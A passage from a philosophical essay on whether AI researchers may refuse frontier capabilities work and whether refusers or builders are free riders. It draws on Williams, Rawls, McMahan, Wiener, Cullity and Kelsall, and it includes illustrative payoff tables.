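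The other reason is that a duty to work wherever one's skills are most needed would have no natural limit. It would apply to chip designers and mathematicians as well as to people who already train models, and they would have to change jobs whenever the need changed. People do have demanding duties in emergencies, but these are brief. A doctor who comes upon a road accident must stop for an hour or so, whereas a duty to build frontier AI could take up years of a researcher's career.

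A critic might answer that frontier AI is an emergency that will last for years. If careless developers could soon cause a catastrophe, and a particular researcher could prevent it by taking a job, her preference for other work would be hard to defend. But few researchers can know either of these things.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known argument for letting people refuse concerns a job that the person thinks is wrong. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) described George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife supports the family, which strains her and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such warfare.

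The older man doesn't much like it either. But he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously. He wants George to have the post partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job. Under utilitarianism, a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, which Williams called negative responsibility. On this view, all that matters is how much harm the research does, and it will do less if George takes the job instead of the enthusiast.

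Williams objected that this makes George's decision depend on somebody else's character. George must spend his working life on something he opposes because the rival is keen, though he could stay at home if the rival were lazy. His opposition counts only as one preference among many, and the others outweigh it. Williams thought it absurd to demand that a man set aside a commitment he has built his life around because the calculation, given other people's plans, goes against it. He called the demand an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant that a person's actions should come from his most serious convictions.

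Williams had a good reply to the charge that George is squeamish and puts his own moral purity ahead of the public good. The charge treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant sensation, which would matter very little compared with a weapons programme. But his reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. That judgement may be mistaken, but calling him squeamish does not show that it is.

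The older chemist's reasoning closely resembles the argument for careful labs. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its AI to behave, describes the company's strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. A researcher in George's position could accept this argument and still decline to take part.

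#### How far the case reaches

George opposes the work itself, so his case doesn't help a researcher who thinks capabilities work is acceptable but would prefer to do something else. She has to rely on her freedom to choose her occupation, which is probably enough to justify her refusal.

The case also cannot show that refusing does any good, because Williams set it up so that the research goes faster if George stays out. A utilitarian might defend the refusal by arguing that it sets an example to other chemists. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of the essay for students, Williams rejects this argument, saying that George's choice is not public enough and that other people's minds are probably made up already. That reply works for George, but Coxon announced his resignation to a very large audience, so a utilitarian could not ignore its effect on others.

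Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. He paired the case of George with that of Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. If Jim declines, all twenty will die, and the captives are begging him to accept. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though wrong about George, and he said that considerations of integrity did not by themselves solve such dilemmas.

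Frontier AI work resembles both examples. If the danger is as great as some researchers think, far more lives are at stake than the twenty in Jim's case. In other respects, a researcher with a job offer is much more like George. Nobody can tell her whom she would save, or whether she would save anyone, and she would be taking on years of work, whereas Jim would have to act only once. Most researchers therefore still seem to be permitted to refuse, though that permission would be less secure for someone with good evidence that her own presence would avert a disaster.

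### Objecting to all wars and objecting to one

Conscientious objectors to military service have faced a harsher version of the same choice. Rawls defined conscientious refusal as noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order, when the authorities know whether the person has complied. He called hidden noncompliance conscientious evasion. Civil disobedience is a public appeal to the majority's sense of justice, usually meant to change a law, whereas a conscientious refuser need not be trying to persuade anyone. He may have religious reasons that his fellow citizens do not share, and he may hope that the occasion to refuse never arises.

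A pacifist objects to all war, while a selective objector opposes a particular war. *Legalizing Selective Conscientious Objection* (Clifford, 2011) lists three moral reasons for selective objection. The objector may believe that the war's aims are unjust, that the army is fighting it immorally, or that its evil effects will probably outweigh any good it achieves. American law exempts sincere pacifists, but not selective objectors, from combat.

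Researchers who refuse to build frontier AI divide in a similar way. One might hold that nobody should ever build a machine more intelligent than people, while another, like Coxon, might object only to building one under present conditions. The second position resembles that of Rawls's "contingent pacifist", who accepts that a just war is possible but thinks states are so likely to fight unjustly in the foreseeable future that he must stay out of their armies.

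Rawls thought selective refusal, or declining to fight in a particular war on grounds of justice, was more valuable than general pacifism. He argued that pacifism threatens a government no more than the celibacy of priests threatens marriage, and that the state can look generous by allowing it. Selective refusal challenges the government's own claims, and if enough people do it, an unjust war may become impossible to continue. Rawls also held that refusal can be a duty when a war's aims are dubious enough and a soldier is likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust orders.

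But this defence of the selective objector assumes that the war is unjust, or at least that he has good grounds for thinking so. Rawls gave the pacifist a more limited defence that applies even to just wars. He thought pacifists were wrong about wars of self-defence, but that governments start unjust wars so often that citizens benefit when some people distrust all wars. He also insisted that the law cannot always give way to conscience, since someone's conscience might require human sacrifice. A society that approves of frontier labs could tolerate refusers for the same reason that Rawls tolerated pacifists, since the labs might misjudge their own work. Declining a job also harms others far less directly than most things people do in the name of conscience.

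#### Volunteers who refuse

Volunteer soldiers are a closer match for AI researchers than conscripts are. According to traditional just war theory, a soldier who obeys the rules of combat does nothing wrong by fighting in an unjust war, because politicians made the decision to go to war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2013) rejects this in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*. He argues that soldiers still decide whether they themselves will fight, and that it cannot be permissible to kill people who have done no wrong in order to achieve unjust aims.

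Enlisting is therefore morally risky. A recruit may fail to notice that a war is unjust, or may notice and fight anyway out of loyalty, habit or fear of punishment. Most countries nevertheless need an army. McMahan proposes letting serving volunteers refuse to fight in particular wars, so that people can enlist without committing themselves to wrongdoing.

He admits that some soldiers would exploit this right to avoid danger, and he sees no good solution. Tests of sincerity often fail. To deter pretenders, an army might have to give even sincere objectors unpleasant duties or make them repay wages they earned in training. Either penalty would be unjust to those who had refused rightly. Coxon incurred a similar penalty when he gave up his unvested shares, although Anthropic presumably designed its vesting rules to keep staff, not to test their consciences.

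McMahan also considers whether selective refusal would hinder just wars. He thinks it would hinder unjust ones more, because soldiers are strongly inclined to believe that their side is in the right, and evidence that a war is unjust is likely to be stronger when it really is unjust.

This argument only partly applies to AI. People who work at a lab are probably inclined to think well of it, so when one of them concludes that its work is wrong, outsiders have some reason to pay attention. But everyone has less evidence to go on. A soldier can learn that his country has invaded a neighbour, whereas a pretraining researcher has to judge a system that does not exist yet. Both sincere refusers and sincere builders will therefore make more mistakes.

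### No one drafts AI researchers

A researcher who turns down a job at OpenAI does not break a law or disobey an order, so she is not a conscientious refuser in Rawls's sense and needs no legal exemption. Clifford makes a similar point about countries without conscription, where citizens who object to a war can choose not to join the army while it lasts.

Nobody is forcing the researcher to build frontier AI. This makes her refusal easier to defend than a conscript's, but it also means she cannot use the conscript's best argument. Much of the case for conscientious objection is that a state should not force people to kill against their convictions. Critics who accept the researcher's right to refuse may still think less of her for using it, and she cannot answer them with an argument against coercion.

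Rawls held that citizens could accept a draft as a fair way of sharing the hazards of national defence. On this view, a conscript who refuses to serve in a just war leaves his share to someone else. No one has assigned AI researchers a share, although critics may think they ought to act as if they had one.

A soldier who disobeys also risks more than an AI researcher who resigns. The soldier may go to prison, while the researcher can usually find another well-paid job and breaks no promise if she works out her notice. Her refusal therefore gives others less reason than a soldier's to be sure that she means it.

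### Staying on but declining tasks

It is harder to say what an employee may refuse while keeping her job. An engineer might refuse to help with a training run that she thinks nobody understands, but want to continue her other work. She took the job voluntarily, and her colleagues have planned around her.

*Immoral Military Service & Selective Conscientious Objection*, a draft paper by Tramel, a philosopher at the West Point military academy, discusses a more severe case. An imaginary Lieutenant Maverick becomes convinced in 2003 that the invasion of Iraq is unjust, and then receives orders to lead a platoon into it. He promised to obey such orders when he accepted his commission. Tramel thinks he would be wrong to refuse, because other people risk their lives relying on that promise, but that he would be more seriously wrong to obey. Those who relied on his obedience took the risk that his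 conscience would forbid it, whereas the Iraqis he would have to kill had taken no such risk.

The same reasoning gives the engineer some support. A lab that recruits people by talking about catastrophic risk can expect some of them to balk, while the public has not agreed to anything. Her promise is also much weaker than an officer's, since few employment contracts require people to obey every instruction. But unlike the lieutenant, she can simply resign, and her colleagues may reasonably ask why she does not.

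Doctors have argued about this for decades. In many countries a doctor may decline to perform abortions, usually on condition that she tells the patient promptly and helps in an emergency. Often she must also refer the patient to a colleague, which some objectors regard as taking part in the abortion. Critics say a doctor who will not provide lawful care should leave the profession or choose a specialty where the issue never comes up. They argue that patients are vulnerable and may have nowhere else to go, that doctors have a legal monopoly on much of the care they provide, and that doctors knew what the profession involved when they joined.

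Most of this does not apply to the engineer. No patient is waiting for the next model, nobody is entitled to it, and she has no licence that keeps competitors out. But she did know what the company does, and this part of the critics' argument has some force against her, most of all when the task she declines is the main part of her job. A pretraining researcher who will do no pretraining is asking to be paid for nothing, and should move to another team or leave. Someone whose job is to test models for hazardous abilities can much more reasonably decline to help make them more capable, as a dermatologist can decline to perform abortions. The engineer who objects to a single run is somewhere in between, and her position is better if such runs are a small part of her work.

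How the engineer refuses matters too. Clifford says that soldiers who object to a war should say so as soon as they decide this, and should stay at their posts until the military releases them. A sailor who waits until five minutes before his ship leaves looks as though he has some other motive. Clifford cites officers who sided with the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Some stayed until the Union army had accepted their resignations, while others walked away or handed over its property. By this standard, the engineer should raise her objection while the company can still plan around it, and should not sabotage the run. She could also offer to take on some dull but necessary work in exchange, which would help show that she is sincere and compensate the colleague who replaces her.

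### Norbert Wiener's letter

In much this spirit, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to help a scientist who was working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. The scientist had asked for a copy of a paper that Wiener had written for the government during the Second World War. In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, Wiener acknowledged that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously sought it. But he wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

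Wiener was a selective objector. During the war he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Such a gun protects people from bombers. He believed that guided missiles could in practice only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and would give civilians at home no protection.

Wiener's forecast turned out to be too sweeping, since armies now use guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. If his right to refuse had depended on the forecast being correct, he would not have had it. On the permissive view he could still refuse, because he had thought seriously about it and the company had no claim on his help. The same applies to an AI researcher whose fears turn out to be exaggerated.

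### What a permission leaves open

Wiener accepted that his refusal would not stop the company from obtaining the paper with enough effort, even if it was out of print, so he called his protest "pro forma". But he was glad that the paper was not readily available, because this gave him the chance to raise the issue. In *Pure Science*, an article in the socialist paper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited utility. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a person can be entitled to do something that has almost no effect. Whether a refusal achieves anything depends on what other people do next.

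Wiener sent other scientists his letter so that they could make "their own independent decisions", rather than telling them to refuse. He would presumably have respected some decisions to accept such work. If researchers may refuse because their careers are their own, others may accept for the same reason, unless the work is wrong in itself, which a permission based on free choice or integrity cannot show.

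The permission to decline limits what labs can say to people who turn them down. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development than to abstain, and it says that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. Someone who likes the odds of that bet has a reason to join, but someone who doesn't can hardly be obliged to take it.

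A researcher who declines to build frontier AI might still owe some other contribution, just as a villager who is free to turn down a job on the levee may have to help pay for it. If frontier labs really do protect the public, their staff can accept that she was free to leave and still complain that she has left them with the burden of keeping her safe.

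## The view that refusing is free riding on others' protection

George Orwell (1945) made this kind of complaint about pacifists in *Notes on Nationalism*. He listed five types of people and a fact that each could not bear to admit. For pacifists, it was that people who "abjure" violence "can only do so because others are committing violence on their behalf". Orwell never wrote the popular version, in which we sleep safely because "rough men" stand ready to do violence for us. The quotation site WIST (2004) traces it to a journalist who paraphrased him in the Washington Times in 1992.

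Orwell claimed only that pacifists depend on soldiers, and depending on others does not by itself wrong anyone. He thought most pacifists were religious or humane people who objected to killing and preferred not to think any further, so he was accusing them of muddled thinking. To accuse them of cheating, a critic needs a principle about when people who benefit from a common effort have to help with it.

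### From pacifists to engineers

In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska (2025) come much closer to accusing Silicon Valley's engineers of cheating. Alexander Karp is chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Nicholas Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. They hold that engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in defending the nation.

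They give two grounds for this. The first is gratitude, because government money and military contracts helped build Silicon Valley, where factories once made all the US Navy's ballistic missiles. This is a weak argument against a 27-year-old Briton like Coxon. The second is that many engineers are protected by "the American security umbrella" but bear none of the burden of maintaining it. This charge of free riding applies to anyone under the umbrella, wherever they were born.

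According to First Things' *Technological Nationalism*, Karp's typical offenders are the Google employees who protested in 2018 against a Department of Defense contract, which Google then decided not to renew. In April 2026 Palantir turned the book into a 22-point post on X. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had drawn 32 million views, said Silicon Valley owed the country a "moral debt", and argued for bringing back the military draft. Another point, quoted in torre.news' *What’s in Palantir’s ‘Technofascist’ manifesto?*, was that AI weapons will be built anyway and the only question is who builds them.

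Palantir would profit if engineers took this advice, but that does not make the advice wrong. A bigger difficulty is that Karp and Zamiska are defending military work. They complain about talented people who build photo-sharing apps and "chat interfaces" for consumers, so they might blame a researcher who stays at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT as much as one who leaves.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) discusses frontier AI itself and argues against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that concerned people and companies must stop building it regardless of what their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if the world cannot agree on one, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They could then stop together for as long as their lead lasted, perhaps two months or six, to learn to control systems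 on the brink of superintelligence. They would release the result just before less careful rivals caught up.

Under this plan, a capabilities researcher at a careful lab helps produce the months of lead that everyone's safety may depend on. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) rejects the plan. He says it rests on the same reasoning as an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic plan, namely that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

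If that reasoning is sound, Coxon is open to a serious complaint. If a careful lab develops the technology first and uses its lead well, he will be as safe as the colleagues who stayed. He will also have a clearer conscience and considerable public admiration, and he will have all this only because most of his colleagues did not do what he did.

### A thousand researchers

Hummel and Lavoie (1994) note in *National Defense and the Public-Goods Problem* that economists treat national defence as the standard example of a public good, though it is not quite a pure one, since the United States could leave Alaska and Hawaii undefended. Like the levee, an army protects people whether or not they help pay for it.

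The temptation to leave the protective work to others can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers could do this work. Each contributor loses 5 points through long hours and abandoned plans, and adds 0.01 points to the security of every researcher, including herself. If *n* researchers contribute, each contributor ends up with 0.01*n* − 5 points and each refuser with 0.01*n*.

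| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each refuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4.99 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0 | 5 |
| 999 | 4.99 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 5 | – |

All 1,000 researchers do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a researcher who refuses saves 5 and loses only 0.01 in security, so she is 4.99 better off. If all of them refuse for this reason, they all get nothing.

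A lone refuser leaves each of her 999 colleagues worse off by 0.01, which none of them would notice, but their losses add up to 9.99, almost twice the burden she avoids. Their grievance is mainly that she gets 9.99 while they get 4.99, and the whole difference is the burden of contributing, which only they carried.

The arithmetic shows why people are tempted to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing is unfair. Members of a price-fixing ring face much the same incentives, and a shopkeeper who profits from the high prices without following the ring's rules doesn't wrong the public.

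### When a benefit creates a debt

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the missing principle in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their own freedom, they have a right to similar restraint from anyone who has benefited from their restraint. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play in a 1964 essay. In *A Theory of Justice* he added two conditions. The institution must be just, and the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits, as someone who boards a tram plainly does, or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

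An army, however, protects people whether they want it or not, and Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that a group cannot simply give people benefits and then demand payment. *Moral free riding* (Cullity 1995) illustrates the point with a man who leaves his shoes outside his house overnight. In the morning he finds that elves have repaired them beautifully, and he then receives a bill. The work is worth the money, but he surely does not have to pay.

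George Klosko answered Nozick by distinguishing two kinds of benefit (Kelsall 2024, *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding*). The value of a discretionary good, such as repaired shoes, depends on a person's tastes, so someone can sensibly say he would rather have kept his money. A presumptively beneficial good, such as defence against attack, is one that practically everybody needs whatever else they want. A person cannot so easily say he would rather have been invaded, and on Klosko's view this is why he must contribute to defence even though he never asked for it.

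Cullity also thinks that people can owe a share of the cost of benefits they did not choose. He imagines a lake where pollution from fishing boats has begun to affect the catch. Every fisherman agrees to stop polluting and to help clean up, except one, who says that he never asked for a cleaner lake and is only carrying on as before. Cullity considers him unfair even if his own pollution is too slight to harm the fish. To distinguish him from the man with the shoes, Cullity proposes that it is unfair for a person who benefits from a scheme to ignore what it requires of her, provided that three conditions hold:

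1. Taking the relevant costs and benefits together, including the cost of doing her part, the scheme leaves her better off.
2. Practically everyone would not be made worse off if people treated all comparable demands as binding.
3. She is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The elves' case fails the second condition. If their bill were binding, every bill for unrequested services would be too, and commerce would become chaotic. The fishermen's case meets the condition because they would all benefit from a general practice of sharing the cost of saving a common livelihood.

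Philosophers disagree about whether unavoidable benefits create debts. Thomas Pogge (2011) answered a letter from a young Israeli who did not want to serve in the army but worried that other people would then be protecting him. Pogge argued that you owe nothing to a fan who promotes your career without being asked, but that you should help your neighbours look after their garden if you often go to sit in it. He concluded that someone who could not realistically leave Israel would have a weaker duty to serve, because they could not avoid the protection.

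Pogge's example of the fan does not really count against Cullity, though, because a general duty to repay unrequested praise would be as chaotic as a duty to pay elves. Cullity seems to be right about benefits that everybody needs and many people must work to supply. His principle is also the hardest on refusers, so if they can answer it, they can answer the others.

### Nobody has set the fare

The charge of free riding fits some people well. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine imposed conscription and barred men who were liable for it from leaving the country. A healthy man who had no objection to the war but hid in Kyiv to avoid the draft knew what a clear rule required of him, and he relied on others to obey it at the risk of their lives.

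Nobody has assigned such a part to a researcher who turns down a frontier lab. Hart's principle concerns people who restrict their freedom under shared rules, and Cullity's concerns what a scheme requires of the people it benefits. No scheme requires people who benefit from frontier AI to help with pretraining. Karp and Zamiska believe that engineers have such obligations, but stating an obligation does not create a scheme that imposes it.

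A critic could fairly answer that the scheme need not be so formal. Cullity describes a newcomer to a district where people leave their shoes outside to ask for repairs. He leaves his shoes out without knowing this, but when somebody mends them he still owes the money, because the custom is reasonable and he has chosen to live there. Perhaps people who worry about AI have a similar custom, that those with the talent to keep a careful lab ahead should do so.

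If there was such a custom, it no longer holds. Alexander himself complains that newcomers to the AI safety community have never heard the case for his plan and that older members scorn it. The most cooperative part of his plan is the joint pause at the end. If the careful companies agreed to that pause, the rule would be to stop making their systems more capable, and a researcher who had already stopped would be complying early.

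The critic has even more trouble meeting Cullity's second condition. Several labs consider themselves the careful one. If the staff of one could claim a researcher's labour because their work protects her, so could the staff of its rivals, and so could people who track asteroids or prepare for pandemics. If every such claim were binding, practically everyone would be worse off.

Kelsall faces a similar problem in arguing that it was unfair to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine, because a duty to be vaccinated against every infectious disease would be too demanding. He therefore limits the duty to schemes that are effective in overcoming emergencies that threaten the basic resources people need for a decent life. Defenders of the labs could limit their claim in the same way, and if they are right about the danger, frontier AI would qualify more easily than most other cases.

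But Kelsall's argument also relies on vaccination being a small burden. He puts the rate of severe reactions at one or two per million doses and considers the inconvenience insignificant compared with the benefits. A career in capabilities work is a much larger burden. An emergency may well oblige people to do something about it without obliging them to do capabilities work for a particular company.

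### What a fair share might be

The public might owe something for its protection even if nobody is obliged to do capabilities work. As with farming, people can usually contribute without taking up a particular occupation. Most people protected by an army pay taxes and never serve, and nobody calls a nurse who stays at her hospital a free rider on the labs.

The obvious reply is that a nurse could not do the work, whereas Coxon could and did. Kelsall similarly argues that people who cannot safely be vaccinated can do their share by keeping their distance, observing hygiene rules and testing themselves regularly. Someone who could have the vaccine but takes only these other precautions does less than her share, he argues, like a passenger who can afford the whole fare and pays half. On this reasoning, a talented researcher who only gives money to a safety charity also does less than her share.

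The free-rider objection works for vaccines because everyone who can be vaccinated is asked to do the same thing, so it is easy to tell what a full contribution is. Frontier AI has no such standard contribution. Researchers who are good at pretraining can often do other useful work, such as testing models for hazardous abilities or advising governments, and nobody can say exactly how much that work is worth compared with pretraining.

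Some of the people closest to the labs seem to agree. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies to Alexander by describing a better kind of pause, in which a company stops its capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and to its products, and resumes training if its competitors don't stop. This conditional pause for companies doesn't directly support an individual who leaves permanently, but Irving plainly regards alignment as a proper use of a capabilities researcher's time.

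The scheme may even need some people to refuse capabilities work. Cullity excludes from a scheme's benefits anything that depends on other people not taking part. In one version of his lake example, a chemical poisons the fish in large amounts but keeps them alive in moderate amounts. If everyone obeyed a rule against using it, the fish would die, so a fisherman who ignores the rule can say that he benefits more from the people who break it than from those who keep it. A rule that every able researcher must do capabilities work would similarly undermine the protection, because nobody would be left to test the models. A researcher who refuses that work and tests models instead therefore supplies part of the protection.

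She has a weaker defence if she leaves to design video games. Her critics could then ask what she is doing about a danger she claims to take seriously. If Pogge's advice to the young Israeli is sound, she should have an answer. Pogge suggested that a man who refused to serve could give away what he gained from policies he thought unjust, for example to a human rights organisation, and could work to improve his country's policies from within. Coxon's promise to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations is this kind of contribution, though he needed some prompting.

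### A burden with a salary

In the example of the thousand researchers, each researcher loses 5 by contributing and gains only a tiny amount of security from her own contribution. Frontier labs differ from this example because they pay extremely well. Suppose that a lab pays each researcher a premium worth 8 over her next best job. If all 1,000 contribute, each gets 10 of security and 8 of extra pay, minus the 5 she loses by contributing, for a total of 13. A lone refuser still gets 9.99. She is 3.01 worse off than if she had contributed, and also worse off than her colleagues, who each get 12.99.

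In this example, refusing leaves a researcher worse off whenever the premium exceeds 4.99. The figures are invented, but Coxon's case does look like this. He gave up a high salary and all his Anthropic shares, while the people who stayed kept theirs. Even if his former colleagues are carrying a burden for him, most people would willingly carry it for the same pay.

Richard Arneson's version of the fair-play principle, which Cullity quotes, extends to unrequested benefits but covers only schemes that cannot feasibly attract enough contributors by also offering them private rewards. An army that needs conscripts may meet this condition, but a lab that fills its posts by paying people does not, so under Arneson's principle its staff have no claim on those who turn the posts down.

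Marcel Verweij makes a related argument about vaccines, which Kelsall sets out and rejects. Verweij says that vaccinated people protect themselves and, with no added burden, protect others too, so they have no complaint against unvaccinated people who benefit. Kelsall replies that many young people were in little danger from COVID-19 and were vaccinated mainly for the sake of others. He also denies that it matters whether protecting others adds a burden. Suppose a man refuses to help pay for mending a private road, and his neighbours tell the workmen to leave out the stretch by his house. The workmen mend it anyway, at no extra charge. Kelsall thinks the man is still free riding, since he gets a good road only because his neighbours paid for the rest.

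Kelsall is probably right about vaccines, but his road example shows why the argument does not carry over to the labs. The neighbours paid for the road, whereas most capabilities researchers are more like the workmen, since they are paid for their work. If anyone is paying for the protection, it is the investors and customers who fund the salaries, and they expect something in return.

Some researchers do give up a lot to work at a careful lab, including better offers elsewhere and a quiet life. The heaviest burden may be moral, and money is poor compensation for that. Orwell's pacifist avoided the guilt of killing because other people were willing to kill. A researcher who shares Coxon's fears, but stays because she thinks careful people must do the work, has to live with the possibility that she is helping to cause a catastrophe. She might well resent a former colleague who avoided this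 burden by leaving and is applauded for it.

Her version of the complaint is the most sympathetic, but it is still hard to see what he owes her. If he had stayed, she would feel no less guilty, and the lab would have two uneasy people instead of one. He could have helped her keep the lab ahead, as she wants, but then she is complaining that he will not join in something he believes is wrong. It is reasonable to ask him to speak of her with respect, but much less reasonable to ask him to share her guilt as a matter of fairness.

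### Whether sincerity is a defence

Coxon says that he left because the work was dangerous, and almost nobody doubts that he meant it. A dispute about vaccines shows how far this motive answers the charge of free riding. Ethan Bradley and Mark Navin argue that people who refuse vaccines, mainly parents refusing them for their children, are generally not free riders. Kelsall reports that they give three reasons. Most refusers are worried about safety or doubt that the vaccine works, and are not hoping to benefit from other people's immunity. Many have never heard of herd immunity, the resistance a population gains to a disease once enough people are immune. And penalties often make refusers more determined, though they ought to persuade someone who is calculating his own advantage.

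Coxon would pass all their tests except the one about ignorance, since he knows the argument for careful labs very well. He doesn't think the labs are protecting him. He also left his job and lost his shares, when a calculating man would have stayed two more months to keep them.

Kelsall thinks that motives like these are irrelevant. He imagines Sally, who visits a country where passengers are trusted to buy their own tickets and travels without one because she does not know the system. When she finds out, she will see that she has been free riding and will want to pay. Her ignorance may excuse her from blame, but she still owes the fare. In the same way, whether a vaccination scheme leaves a person better off is a matter of fact, and someone who refuses because of a conspiracy theory is wrong about it. Kelsall admits that calling such people free riders is unlikely to change their minds,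 because they will not think the description fits them.

He must be right that sincerity is not enough. Sincerity is a reason to think better of someone, but it does not determine what they owe. If it did, a man who had sincerely convinced himself that all fares are theft could ride the trams for free, and the other passengers would have no grounds for complaint.

This matters for Coxon because his support for a ban on improving model capabilities looked like good evidence that he was not a free rider. It is still good evidence about his maxim. But Cullity's stubborn fisherman would also be glad if nobody cleaned up the lake and everyone went on polluting it, so he claims no special privilege. Cullity answers that this preference is irrational because the fisherman's livelihood depends on the fish. Whatever he says, he needs what the others are providing, and he treats himself as a special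 case when he declines to help.

Coxon can avoid this answer only if his preference is rational. He does not have to be right about everything, but the danger has to be real enough that a sensible person could want the work to stop. Cullity's first condition then probably fails, because the work does not leave Coxon better off, and the third probably fails too, because he has a legitimate objection to the scheme.

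The third condition also makes motive matter again to some extent. Cullity says that the refusal must itself be a way of raising the objection, because otherwise gangsters could cheat their partners and excuse themselves by pointing out that extortion is wrong. A researcher who leaves because he is bored cannot later use Coxon's reasons to justify leaving. Coxon meets the condition, since his posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Someone who quietly stays away from the labs because of the danger may meet it too, although nobody else can tell whether she does.

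Pogge recognised that a project can be both objectionable and protective. He accepted that the Israeli army protected the young man who wrote to him. But he thought that it also served an unjust policy of settlement in the West Bank, and that much of the protection was needed only because of that policy. The young man could therefore tell those who served that he was refusing to take part in an injustice. A researcher who refuses to build frontier AI may want to make the same argument about careful labs, that they offer to protect us from a race they are helping to run. If that is true, he does not owe them his labour.

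## The view that builders, not refusers, are the free riders

If frontier AI endangers everyone, the free-rider objection applies to the people who build it. A researcher who refuses is like a household that doesn't pipe its waste into a shared lake. She gives up a salary and perhaps some shares, and she makes everyone a little safer, including the colleagues who carry on building. Those colleagues benefit from whatever safety her restraint provides and keep their own salaries, without holding back themselves.

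### Restraint as a public good

An early version of this argument was about companies. In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology executives published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* (2023), pointed out that nobody could enforce such a pause. If some companies stopped voluntarily, the others would have a financial interest in carrying on, because they would get ahead and still share in the benefits of the safer development that the pause had made possible. He thought countries could do the same, so if America restricted its research, China and Japan could free ride. He wanted regulation with penalties including heavy fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

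Juvshik did not discuss individual researchers. He also called AI itself a public good, because it could diagnose patients and take over dangerous jobs. On that description, a company that pauses leaves others to produce something useful. His argument counts against companies that don't pause only if the public needs caution more than speed, as he clearly believed.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe a similar temptation. A company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but shares the benefits with everybody, so it has a reason to leave safety to others. On this description, builders are free riders only if they neglect safety. Anthropic could accept that without changing its plans. The argument that all builders are free riders needs the stronger claim that the missing public good is restraint from building frontier AI.

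In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett treats "mutual restraint" as a separate category of cross-border public good and devotes a chapter to "agreeing what states ought not to do". His examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing and on some biotechnology research (in a table reproduced in Katja Grace's *Friendly AI as a global public good*, 2016). Diverting an asteroid requires building something, but mutual restraint costs no money because states supply it by not acting. It is still hard to sustain, since each state may gain by breaking the agreement.

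Grace applied Barrett's scheme to governments that might build superintelligence. She classed not racing and not seizing the benefits for one country as mutual restraint. She classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence as "single best effort", because one successful solution could serve everyone, as one asteroid defence could. Her division also fits an individual researcher who moves from pretraining to alignment, since he supplies some restraint by leaving pretraining and some effort by working on alignment.

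In *Book Review* (2009), a review of Barrett's book, Jonathan Anomaly criticised Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. Anomaly observed that many people have no informed opinion about these techniques, and that Barrett relied on a few pessimistic forecasts that later progress might refute. Anomaly thought the idea of a public good was useful because everyone can recognise some outcomes as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments.

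People who build frontier AI can make a similar complaint. A patient who hopes that AI will find a cure for her illness may not regard restraint as a benefit. But almost everyone can recognise that human extinction is bad, so disagreements about restraint in AI are mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe is unlikely enough, restraint isn't a public good, and builders aren't free riding on anyone.

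### What builders gain and others lose

Suppose again that there are 1,000 researchers, but that their work now endangers everyone instead of protecting them. Each builder gains 5 points from pay and interesting work, but lowers every researcher's security, including his own, by 0.01 points. If *n* researchers build, each builder ends up with 5 − 0.01*n* points and each refuser with −0.01*n*.

| Number who build | Each builder gets | Each refuser gets |
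|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4.99 | −0.01 |
| 500 | 0 | −5 |
| 999 | −4.99 | −9.99 |
| 1,000 | −5 | – |

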